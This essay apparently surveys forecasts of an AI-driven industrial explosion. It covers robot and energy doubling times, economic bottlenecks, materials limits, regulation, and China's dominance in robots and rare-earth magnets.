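The slower figure is more reliable. When a model uses the lowest of five imperfect cost estimates, it tends to use one that is too low. The limits on how cheaply companies could build short-lived equipment are also rough guesses by Anthropic's Claude, not based on measurements.

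An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* thinks smaller machines could make the economy grow much faster. Many industrial processes run five times as fast when every dimension is five times smaller, because tools and parts travel shorter distances. The engineer estimates that a self-copying machine shop at this scale would double in about five weeks. Its products would weigh 125 times less, so the tiny economy would have to build a larger one before it could make full-sized goods. Some equipment, including ovens and electric motors, doesn't speed up as much, and a single slow step could hold back the rest.

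### Experience curves

New technology could speed up growth further. Todd uses an experience curve in which the cost of robots falls 20% each time cumulative production doubles, so it halves after about three doublings. The same resources can then make twice as many robots, so Forethought assumes that the growth rate doubles too.

There are no good data on robots, so Forethought looks at other industries. Costs halve after production doubles 1 to 2.5 times in computer hardware and similar products, 1 to 10 times in chemicals and 2 to 10 times in energy. For the economy as a whole, the figure is about 3, measured in doublings of research spending instead of units produced. Computer chips are an extreme case at 0.2. From these figures, Forethought estimates that the number of robots will double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

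Suppose the doubling time halves with every three doublings, and the first doubling takes a year. The next four would take 9.5, 7.6, 6.0 and 4.8 months. If the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into just under five years. As with Ord's vertical asymptotes, this can't happen in practice, because factory construction times would eventually stop shrinking.

A reader of Forethought's essay objects that the curves describe how quickly humans learn, and that a more intelligent AI should learn more from each robot it builds. This is plausible. AI might make a few large improvements at the start and then progress along the same curve, or it might make the whole curve steeper. A steeper curve would matter far more after many doublings.

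A bigger problem is that robots would be a small part of a fast-growing economy. In Binder's model, even free robots and computing would raise growth only slightly. For the growth rate to double, the cost of factories, power plants and machine tools would have to halve as well. Forethought acknowledges that growth could be held back by a single type of capital whose cost falls slowly as more of it is produced.

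### Extending the curve by nine orders of magnitude

Forethought also uses experience curves to guess how fast robots could eventually double. Companies have made fewer than 100,000 humanoids so far. If robots could use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth and each needed 100 watts, like a human body, the planet could support about 100 trillion of them, a billion times the number made so far.

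The calculation starts from a doubling time of one year and asks how much production must grow for the doubling time to fall tenfold:

| Growth in production needed for a tenfold fall | Total fall | Final doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000-fold | 63-fold | about 6 days |
| 1,000-fold | 1,000-fold | about 9 hours |
| 10-fold | billionfold | about 0.03 seconds |

The last result is absurd because light travels only about 9,000 kilometres in 0.03 seconds, less than a quarter of the way around the Earth. An order for a part couldn't reach a factory on the other side of the planet before the number of robots had doubled.

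The slower versions would also run short of energy. Producing a kilogram of steel takes about 13 megajoules, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, so the steel for an 80-kilogram robot takes about 1,000 megajoules. When the planet is half full, each existing robot has 100 watts to spare. At that rate, collecting enough energy for the steel alone would take about four months. Doubling in six days would be possible only much earlier, while each robot still had far more power available.

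The method fails because an experience curve has no lower limit. It leaves out physical constraints such as the energy needed to make steel and the speed of a signal. A fivefold uncertainty in how quickly producers learn also changes the final answer by a factor of about 16 million. Experience curves are more useful for the first few doublings, where fast and slow learning still give similar results.

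### Flies, rats and algae

Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, and rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, can do so in weeks. Forethought takes this as evidence that machines complex enough to rebuild an economy could eventually double in number at a similar pace.

The comparison shows that no law of physics prevents an object with a brain from copying itself within days or weeks, though a rat gets its energy and most of its complex chemicals from food made by other organisms, while an automated industry would have to start with rock, air and sunlight. Algae and some bacteria start with simple ingredients and light, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances, and they don't make anything as large and rigid as a bridge.

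### How fast could a power supply copy itself?

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder uses energy to estimate the maximum growth rate. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than 1/10 a day, even if everything else takes no energy, so it needs at least 6.9 days to double.

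With present technology, power severely limits growth. If the whole economy ran on electricity from ordinary solar panels, it could double no faster than every 17 months (a growth rate of 0.48 a year), compared with about every seven months if it kept burning fossil fuels. Most of a solar panel's weight is there so it can survive outdoors for 25 years, much longer than a rapidly growing economy needs.

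Binder designs a solar panel to last one year. It is a thin plastic film, like the sheets farmers spread over soil, that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. Its light-absorbing layers are perovskites, materials that work when only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre weighs 100 grams, takes 4.1 megajoules to make and supplies an average of 40 watts, so it generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day.

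The rest of the grid takes longer. With iron-air batteries for the night and a power line 1,000 kilometres long, the payback time rises to 10.4 days. The factories that make all this also take energy to build. A smelter normally spreads that cost over decades, but in an economy that doubles every two weeks the average smelter is less than three weeks old. Binder includes this cost as a second term:

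1 = 10.4g + 154g²

Here g is the growth rate per day. The solution is about 0.054, or a doubling time of 13 days. Including the time needed to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. Designs with shorter lines or no batteries double every 9 to 23 days.

More efficient production could shorten this, but the laws of thermodynamics set a minimum amount of energy for extracting a metal from its ore. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. If every material could be produced with its minimum energy, the payback time for the same grid, excluding the factories, would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4.

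### Could the rest of the economy keep up?

These figures limit how fast the energy supply can grow, but the rest of the economy might not keep up. In Binder's model of present industry, making energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, so industry would still take five or six months to double. Steel mills and machine tools would then limit growth, and faster growth would require redesigning them as drastically as the solar panels.

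Long production times for chips could make this hard. An advanced wafer now takes about 90 days to make. If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would grow almost fiftyfold in that time, so chipmakers would have to start making the chips for each new robot when the economy was about one fiftieth of its size at the robot's completion. Cutting production to 30 days would reduce the growth over that period to less than fourfold. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could plausibly slow growth more than energy does, but finds their limits much harder to calculate.

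Some of the energy technology doesn't exist yet either. The design assumes decades of engineering progress, and one of the battery's catalysts would have to last a year, but researchers have demonstrated it only for hundreds of hours. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* argues that people have thought carefully about how capable AI might become, but not about how hard particular technologies would be to develop. Binder's calculation likewise shows that a grid could double in weeks without breaking the laws of physics, but doesn't estimate how many failed batteries engineers would have to test first.

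### Nanotechnology

The last stage Forethought describes is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss this stage and the case for an economy that doubles every week in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

Smaller machines can copy themselves faster partly because they have more surface for their weight, which lets them take in materials more quickly. Bacteria multiply faster than rats for similar reasons. Nanotechnology could also replace the long supply chains behind modern chips if one kind of machine could make every part in one place.

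Tiny machines would still need energy, but batteries can't store more than their chemical bonds can hold, and wires need a certain amount of metal to carry power over a long distance. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, a nanotechnological economy that stored power for the night and sent it across a country would therefore take weeks to double. Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days for an economy that did all its work beside its solar panels.

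Such growth couldn't last long on Earth. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on the Earth's surface could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now, which leaves room for fewer than twelve doublings. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in less than twelve years, and one that doubled every 16 days would reach it in about six months.

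## Could a few missing tasks, materials or permissions stop the growth?

Industry can double every year only if machines can do all the work, there is enough metal and energy, and people allow the construction. Economists who expect ordinary growth mostly doubt the first condition, because they think a few tasks that machines can't do would hold back everything else.

### When the slowest task sets the pace

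Suppose that building a pumping station takes twenty tasks, each requiring a day of human work. Robots learn to do nineteen of them at almost no cost, but people still have to find out why each new pump vibrates. A station now takes one day of human work instead of twenty, so if all the workers move to fault-finding, they can finish twenty times as many stations. After that, more robots would not increase the number of working stations, because each extra station would stand idle until someone had checked its pump.

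The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy if no task can replace another. If people still do a share f of the tasks, output can rise at most 1/f-fold, which is fourfold for a quarter of the tasks and a hundredfold for one in a hundred. The economist Pascual Restrepo calls such work bottleneck work. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises his definition, the supply of this work must keep growing for the economy to keep growing, or else the value of an extra hour of it rises without limit.

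Bottlenecks also slow GDP growth. As machines make goods cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on things that machines can't provide, an effect economists call cost disease. If machine-made goods had fallen to 5% of all spending, doubling their output in a year would raise GDP by only about 5%. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that this effect could keep growth limited even after machines had taken over nearly every task.

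The sceptics have some historical support. Electricity, cars and computers changed how people live, but American output per person kept growing at about 2% a year. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, the economist Matt Clancy said "we've had transformative technologies before without explosive growth". He still gave explosive growth some chance, because growth has accelerated before and has sometimes reached double digits.

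Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reply in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that none of those technologies could replace workers in general, so the supply of labour still limited growth. This is a good reason to treat AI as a special case, provided it can do nearly all the work.

### A delay or a ceiling?

Binder argues that bottlenecks would only delay an industrial explosion. In his example, one task in twenty has not yet been automated. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, which would take roughly ten years by his estimates for today's economy, and he expects people to have worked out how to automate the remaining tasks by then.

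Raising the limit from twentyfold to fortyfold means automating half of the remaining human work, and the next doubling means automating half of what is left. For the economy to keep doubling every year, the share of work done by humans would have to halve every year.

Automating the last few tasks may be easier than it sounds. Suppose machines take over one percentage point of all tasks each year. Reducing the human share from 100% to 50% takes fifty years and doubles the limit on output. Going from 10% to 5% also doubles the limit but takes only five years, and going from 2% to 1% takes one. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that steady automation would produce slow growth at first and extremely fast growth near the end. The last tasks would also be very valuable, so companies would have a strong incentive to automate them.

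But those tasks might be the last to be automated because they are the hardest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports a finding by the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) that automation can drive explosive growth only if it removes every weak link in production. An economy that had automated nineteen tasks in twenty could then go a long time without explosive growth.

Land was a lasting bottleneck before the Industrial Revolution. According to *Explosive growth from substitution*, cities and early industry grew between 1600 and 1800, but a shortage of land held them back. Around 1800, steam power let producers rely much less on land, and growth took off. The bottleneck eventually gave way, as Binder would expect, but it took two centuries.

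It also matters which tasks still need people, since machines can build factories without being able to sing or look after children. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse separate physical expansion from GDP, which cost disease could hold down even as the number of factories grew rapidly. Forecasts of slow GDP growth and of a huge number of factories could therefore both be right. They conflict only if industry itself still needs people, for example to find faults in a new chip factory.

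### What if tasks can partly replace one another?

The 1/f limit assumes that no task can replace another at all. In practice, an engineer could install a spare pump in each station, so that a fault mattered less and people had fewer of them to find. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 if they can't replace each other at all. For σ between 0 and 1, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for the largest possible gain can be written as:

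largest gain in output = (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

The table shows how many times output could rise:

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 89 | 36,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 32 | 3,200 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 | 128 |

Studies of the American economy estimate the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87, so Erdil and Besiroglu regard 0.33 as pessimistic. However, those studies measure how easily machines have replaced workers in general. They provide little evidence about the tasks that would still need people once machines did everything else.

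The formula rests on two other optimistic assumptions. The first is that machines do an unlimited amount of the automated work. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. The second is that displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. If they couldn't, the gain with 5% of tasks left and σ at 0.33 would be 4.5-fold instead of 89-fold, and with σ at 0 there would be no gain. Retraining displaced workers, such as teaching accountants to find faults in pumps, could therefore matter as much as building more robots.

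### When would physical work stay human?

In Restrepo's 2025 model, AI can do any human task if it has enough computing power. As computing power grows, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, and workers' share of income falls towards zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes one assumption by making physical tasks far more expensive to automate than mental ones. This reflects Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people do easily, such as walking or picking up a cup, are hard for computers.

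Bara finds two conditions under which people would remain essential:

- Computing power stops growing before there is enough of it to do the physical bottleneck work that people do.
- Computing power grows without limit, but no amount of it can automate at least one essential physical task.

Neither condition necessarily stops growth. In Bara's version of the second case, σ is 1, so more mental work can always make up for a lack of physical work:

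growth = (1 − β) × growth in computing + β × growth in human physical work

Here β is the share of income that goes to physical workers, and growth in human physical work includes productivity gains. If β is 0.5 and human physical work doesn't grow, output grows half as fast as computing power. Computing power has recently grown 2.5-fold a year, and at that pace output would double about every 18 months. So people can be essential without capping output, unless tasks are harder to replace than Bara assumes.

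Bara also gives a numerical example in which AI could take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. The 92 years depend on a questionable assumption that the world's AI chips perform 10^22 operations a year. The paper's introduction gives the same number in FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, and this fits the number of chips companies have sold. With the per-second figure, the wait for physical work falls to about six years.

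The wait would lengthen again if AI had to replace more than the example's roughly 500,000 full-time workers. Replacing two billion physical workers would take about 47 years at Bara's 22% annual growth in computing power, or about ten years at the recent pace. Bara also assumes that an hour of physical work takes 10^21 operations, nearly 300 times the central estimate of what the brain uses. These uncertainties make the example a poor guide to dates.

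Limits on computing alone seem unlikely to make the second condition hold, since human brains control human bodies with a finite amount of computing. If robots never took over a physical task, the reason would more likely be the limits of robot hands, the law or what customers want.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so low

The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI takes over by the average saving on each. He put the share at a little under 5% and the saving at about 14%, which raises productivity by about 0.7%. Extra investment brings the gain in GDP to roughly 1%.

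Binder objects that this estimate essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 capabilities for a decade. That assumption already looks dated, since researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But the estimate is reasonable if AI takes over so few tasks. Even if AI did 5% of tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, output could rise by only about 5% under the 1/f formula.

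Acemoglu estimates that machines will take over about one task in twenty, while in Binder's example they take over nineteen in twenty. Acemoglu and Binder therefore disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about how an economy works.

### How likely are the objections to hold?

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% a year. They estimate how likely each of nine objections is to prevent it if AI can do most or all human work:

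| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation | 10–33% |
| Scarce land, energy or physical capital | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | 10–33% |
| AI that people can't rely on to do what they want | 10–33% |
| Official statistics that miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research that is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| A preference for work done by people | 1–10% |
| The record of earlier technologies | 1–10% |
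| Limits set by physics | 1–10% |

Several small risks can add up to a large one. If each of the first five objections had a 20% chance of being right and each of the other four had a 5% chance, there would be only about a 27% chance that all nine were wrong, assuming they were independent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are linked. If tasks turned out to be easy to replace, for example, several objections would become weaker at once. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if such AI is developed.

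One estimate of the risk from scarce inputs starts from history. Growth has become about thirty times faster since the start of agriculture, and in that time population growth has become the one new bottleneck. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth becomes ten times faster than it is now. The final estimate is lower because present evidence suggests that output rises almost in proportion to labour and capital.

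Erdil and Besiroglu also find that slow investment would prevent explosive growth only if the stock of physical capital grew much more slowly than the rest of the economy. In their test case, if the world's stock of machines and buildings could grow by 30% a year, delays in investment would be no reason to rule out explosive growth. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for a sustained period while it was catching up with richer countries, and by about 15% at its fastest. They think doubling this record is plausible if AI helps with the building.

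Their model of delays shows how long investment could lag. If g is growth without delays and T is the typical delay in years, then:

growth with delays = (√(1 + 4gT) − 1) / 2T

If g is 0.6, a typical delay of 1.7 years lowers growth to 0.37. A five-year delay lowers it to 0.26, which is almost exactly 30% a year, so only longer delays would bring growth below the threshold. Most factories take less than five years to build, although a new leading-edge chip factory can take nearly that long.

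Binder's estimates for the transition imply that growth might not be explosive at first. If electricity generation took four to five years to double, it would grow by 15% to 19% a year, only slightly faster than China at its peak. The second doubling would take a little over two years, with growth above 30% a year.

Since 2023, economists have mostly refined the conditions for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti's work on weak links and Restrepo's on bottlenecks show how much growth depends on the last tasks to be automated, while Binder uses input-output tables to model hundreds of industries instead of a single stock of capital. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) mentions Davidson's work on the demanding conditions under which automating AI research would make growth explosive, and concludes that forecasts remain extremely sensitive to their assumptions. An older version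 of Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* found that standard models allow anything from falling output to infinite output in a finite time. Better models won't narrow that range much without evidence on how quickly machines can take over the last few tasks in real factories.

### Would copper run out?

Miners have used up much of the best copper ore. Average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. When the copper content halves, miners have to dig up and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of copper, so they need roughly twice as much machinery.

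*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much worse this would get as the economy grew:

| Size of the economy | Copper in the ore | Mining machinery per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1 |
| Twice as large | 0.37% | 1.4 times |
| Five times as large | 0.25% | 2 times |
| Ten times as large | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

When rock contains less than about 0.1% copper, the copper atoms are mostly locked inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as extracting copper from ore. Copper could run short before miners have to turn to such rock. People have mined about 800 million tonnes so far, and nearly all of it is still in use. An economy ten times as large would need another 7.2 billion tonnes if it used as much copper per unit of output as today's, but estimates of all the copper left to mine, including undiscovered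 deposits, are 5 to 6 billion tonnes.

Industry would therefore have to use less copper, and aluminium could replace much of it. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large, which is acceptable in most factories but awkward in a robot's wrist. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, so energy for smelting would limit its supply long before ore did.

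More expensive ore would hardly slow economic growth because mining is such a small part of the economy. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed twenty times as much capital, Binder's estimate of the maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75 a year. That calculation assumes that more capital can always produce more metal.

Some rarer metals are harder to replace. Many strong electric motors contain dysprosium, which helps their magnets work at high temperatures. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of material for each tonne of dysprosium. Ferrite magnets don't need dysprosium but have only about a tenth of the magnetic energy, so robots using them would need bigger motors or different designs.

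There is more time to adapt to a shortage of land. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. If built-up land grew in step with output, output could double about six times before habitable land ran out.

### Oil and electricity

Oil would run short much sooner. People have used about 1.57 trillion barrels, and about 1.5 trillion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that a third of the oil used so far, roughly 500 billion barrels, went into building today's machines, buildings and infrastructure. Quadrupling the economy would require three more sets of the same size, which would use up the remaining 1.5 trillion barrels.

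That leaves none for cars, planes or plastics during the expansion. If those uses are included, Binder estimates that each additional set would take 700 billion to 1 trillion barrels. The remaining oil would then run out when the economy was about 2.5 to 3 times its present size. Natural gas could last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal for much longer, but burning that much of either would do enormous damage to the climate.

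An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would need about 1.4 times as much electricity for the same output. It would also need more capital for each unit of energy, because it would have to build all its solar panels, batteries or reactors in advance. The table shows the maximum growth with factories staffed day and night, using projected costs for 2030 and leaving out construction lags and consumption:

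| Energy source | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as capital-intensive | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear power | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

The solar figure is probably too high for an economy that runs at night, since four hours of storage don't last until morning. Factories could do some of their work only in daylight, but their machines would then be idle much of the time. Allowing for longer storage and for construction lags, a doubling time of two years or more seems realistic at these costs. The switch would still slow growth much less than a permanent shortage of workers does now.

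### Who would buy everything?

Demand for physical goods could also limit growth. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is only a little over three doublings, which a fast-growing industry could complete within about a decade. Growth beyond that would depend on new wants, such as custom-built mansions.

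Growth also depends on who has the money. In Restrepo's model, total wages stay at or above their pre-AGI level, but their share of output shrinks towards zero. Most of the new spending power would then belong to the owners of machines. If they didn't share it, factories could have too few paying customers even while billions of people still needed houses. Output could still grow if the owners kept investing for their own purposes.

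Some people would prefer to buy from other people. Human chess players, for example, still earn a living although computers play far better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that such preferences apply to 5% to 10% of current tasks. *What Will Remain for People to Do* adds two other reasons why people might keep working: they may be relatively better at some tasks, and some decisions may call for human moral judgement. People's relative advantage wouldn't limit output, because machines could do the same work if it were worth using them for it. Requiring a person to approve every decision could limit output, since people can review only so many in a day.

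### Permits and public refusal

Governments could slow growth by taking a long time to approve projects. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* forecasts that powering AI will require a 10% to 20% increase in American gas production. It says the country is technically able to supply the gas, pipelines and power plants, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.

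A slow permit matters less if a company can apply years in advance and buys its steel only after approval. A two-year wait then delays the first plants but ties up little capital, and later plants could open on schedule if the company had applied for enough permits. A refusal is more serious, because the company then needs another site, and even a rich economy could run out of places where people would accept a smelter.

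Binder doubts that refusing permission could stop the growth altogether. If one American state banned the robots, builders could move to another, and countries that held back would worry about rivals that didn't. Erdil and Besiroglu note that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports from the 1780s to the 1840s, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway. Erdil and Besiroglu expect controls on AI to be more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

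The comparison with smuggled blueprints works better for software than for heavy industry, because a government can see a steelworks from a satellite, while a better algorithm is hard to detect. A small country that welcomed robots would also need imported chips or ASML's lithography machines. A few governments that agreed to restrict such exports could hold back many others for years. But the agreement would have to last, and its members would give up a great deal of wealth.

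Voters might have good reasons to give up that wealth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a 2024 analysis by Jones of growth that comes with some risk of human extinction. Each extra dollar adds less to people's welfare as they get richer, so even enormous growth may not be worth a small risk of extinction. Public refusal would be more likely to last if AI had already caused visible disasters.

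### Slow adoption

Companies often take years to make good use of a new technology because they have to retrain staff and reorganise work before productivity rises. At first, the effort can make them look less productive. In a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI and jobs, Tawil describes a group of experts who expect that unreliable AI and the difficulty of changing organisations will slow adoption significantly. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* argues that AI's effects will resemble those of past technologies unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

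Binder replies that slow adoption would at worst delay an industrial explosion. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years make little difference to whether the explosion eventually happens. He also expects bringing in AI workers to be more like hiring skilled people than like adopting trains or cars. People have already adopted generative AI faster than they did personal computers or the internet.

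A long enough delay would prevent explosive growth, however, by spreading the same gains over more years. If full automation eventually raised output 10,000-fold, an even rise over 80 years would mean growth of 12% a year, well below the 30% threshold. To reach 30% a year, the same increase would have to happen within about 35 years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition, so growth during a slow transition could be above or below the threshold.

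Robots will probably spread more slowly than chatbots. Anyone with a phone can try a chatbot in a minute, but a factory owner has to wait for a robot, rearrange the work around it and find someone to repair it. New factories could avoid some of this delay by designing the work for robots from the start. Reluctant owners of old factories would matter most at the beginning, when almost every factory is old. In an industry that doubled every year, half of all factories would be less than a year old, so these owners would soon matter very little.

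## Which countries can build robots at scale?

China is the only country that makes humanoids in the tens of thousands, and it installs more factory robots each year than all other countries combined. Japan, Germany and a few others still supply many of the robots and parts that Chinese factories use. But robot makers almost everywhere depend on magnets from China.

### Who installs and who makes industrial robots

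The industry's trade association publishes the standard count, most recently in the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. It covers industrial robots, which are mostly programmable arms that weld, paint or move parts. Factories installed just over 600,000 of them in 2025. These were the six largest markets:

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Share of world total |
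|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 6% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 5% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% | 4% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% | 2% |

Germany accounts for 41% of robot installations in the European Union, so the EU installed about 60,000, or 10% of the world total. *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (Popa, 2026) reports that EU installations fell 11%.

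China's share of the robots already at work is smaller because its boom is recent. China had 2.03 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to China Daily (2025), about 4.5 times as many as Japan, which had the second most. If China scrapped old robots at the same rate as the rest of the world, it ended 2025 with about 2.3 million, or 46% of the world's 5 million.

These figures count robots by where they are installed, regardless of who made them. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese companies supplied 195,000, or 55%, of the robots installed in China in 2025. That is about a third of the world total, not counting those companies' exports. Foreign brands sold the other 159,000, 27% more than the year before, and they probably still supply most of the world's industrial robots. Some of these brands, including Switzerland's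 ABB and Japan's Fanuc, build robots in China, so the country's share of production is larger than its companies' share of sales.

### Humanoids are almost all Chinese

China's lead is much greater in humanoids. Chinese companies shipped 95% of nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures cited in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Counts of total shipments differ widely, but estimates of China's share are close. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) and Tao and Zhang both put it at 97%. Sales figures may miss humanoids that companies such as Tesla build for their own use, but Tesla has made too few to affect China's lead much.

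Chinese customers bought about 78% of the humanoids in IDC's count, and customers elsewhere bought roughly 5,500. Non-Chinese companies shipped only about 1,250 in total, so at least three quarters of the humanoids sold outside China came from Chinese companies. The business is still small, with revenue of about $740 million in six months.

### Why China leads

A humanoid's joints contain many of the same kinds of parts as an electric car, including motors, magnets, bearings and the electronics that control the current. McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* gives shares of world manufacturing capacity for four parts of a shoulder joint:

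| Part | China | Japan | Germany | South Korea | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | 90% | 3% | – | – | 3% | 4% |
| Precision bearings | 40% | 25% | 20% | – | – | 15% |
| Position sensors | 40% | 30% | 15% | – | – | 15% |
| Driver boards and power electronics | 30% | 20% | – | 15% | – | 35% |

A dash means that any share is included under "elsewhere".

The overlap between car and robot parts also makes suppliers less dependent on large orders from robot makers. A company that already makes motors for a million cars can make some for robots and stay in business if few robots sell. The overlap helps less with parts that cars don't need, such as strain wave reducers.

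Chinese suppliers and assemblers are also close together. AgiBot is in Shanghai and Unitree is in Hangzhou, about an hour away by train. Leaderdrive, which makes strain wave reducers, is in nearby Suzhou. Tuopu, a car-parts company that is moving into robot joints, is in Ningbo. If a gearbox fails a test, an engineer can take it back to the factory the same day and discuss a new design. A robot maker in California that orders from the same supplier might wait weeks for the next version.

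The Chinese government has supported the robotics industry for about ten years. Its current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). In the plan, the government expects humanoids to become commercial only towards the end of the period, and AI to spread widely among ordinary industrial robots over five to ten years. The state has also committed $138 billion to a venture capital fund for robotics, AI and other advanced industries, as McKinsey notes.

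China's government has a 2026 target of 10,000 AI-powered robots working in commercial settings, according to *'China shock 3.0' is coming. And it'll be AI-powered robots* (Greeven, 2026). Chinese companies ship that many humanoids in a few months, so the target seems meant to put robots to work rather than to increase production. Greeven expects robots to make up for China's shrinking workforce and to become a major export.

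It is hard to tell how much the Chinese government's plans have contributed. Chinese companies raised their share of the home market for industrial robots from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, but the electric-car boom created many customers in the same years. The share then slipped to 55% in 2025, when Chinese carmakers installed a record number of robots. The federation expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5% to 10% a year until 2029. At that rate the market would take at least seven years to double, so the federation does not expect anything like an industrial explosion in this period, even in the leading country.

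### The magnet in a robot's motor

In most robot motors, current in copper coils creates a magnetic field that pushes against permanent magnets. Stronger magnets produce more force in the same space, so robot makers use the strongest common type, made of neodymium, iron and boron. Praseodymium, a similar metal, usually replaces some of the neodymium. Both are light rare earths.

When a robot holds a heavy box, a large current flows through the motors in its joints and heats their coils. Neodymium magnets are easier to demagnetise when hot, so the field from the coils can permanently weaken them. Replacing a little of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium, which are heavy rare earths, prevents this but makes the magnets somewhat less strong to begin with. By weight, terbium is 2.5 times as effective as dysprosium but more than four times as expensive.

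Alden, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, estimates that a humanoid contains 2 to 4.5 kilograms of these magnets. Robot makers don't disclose which grade they use, so Alden assumes magnets that tolerate 120 to 150 °C, because the coils in a typical joint motor can reach 155 °C and the magnets stay cooler. Each robot would then require 35 to 79 grams of dysprosium, using a technique that puts it only where it is most needed. Using magnets one heat grade higher could increase that amount by half.

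A million humanoids a year would need only about 57 tonnes of dysprosium, or two or three lorry loads. Ten million, the most that Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030, would take about 12% of the world's present supply of heavy rare earths. Electric cars already use 31%, as much as 26 million humanoids would. A car contains only about half as much magnet material as a humanoid, but its motor runs hotter, so its magnets need a higher proportion of heavy rare earths.

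The light rare earths could run short at about the same rate. Ten million humanoids would need 9,000 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium, about a tenth of what the world sold in 2024. On these figures, China could make millions of robots a year without using up the world's supply. Other countries would have more trouble getting rare earths, because China refines more than 90% of them and nearly all of the heavy ones.

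### What the export controls did

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began to require a licence for each export order of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and of magnets that contain them. Shortages appeared within weeks. Elon Musk said in April that the controls had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot, and in May Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets.

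In October 2025, China announced much wider export controls, which covered five more elements and, for the first time, goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* gives the threshold as 0.1% of an item's value, or $30 of material in a $30,000 robot. An American company could therefore have needed China's permission to sell a robot from its own factory to a customer in Germany. The United States has long applied similar rules to foreign-made chips.

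China suspended the October controls for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The two governments are still negotiating a lasting trade deal.

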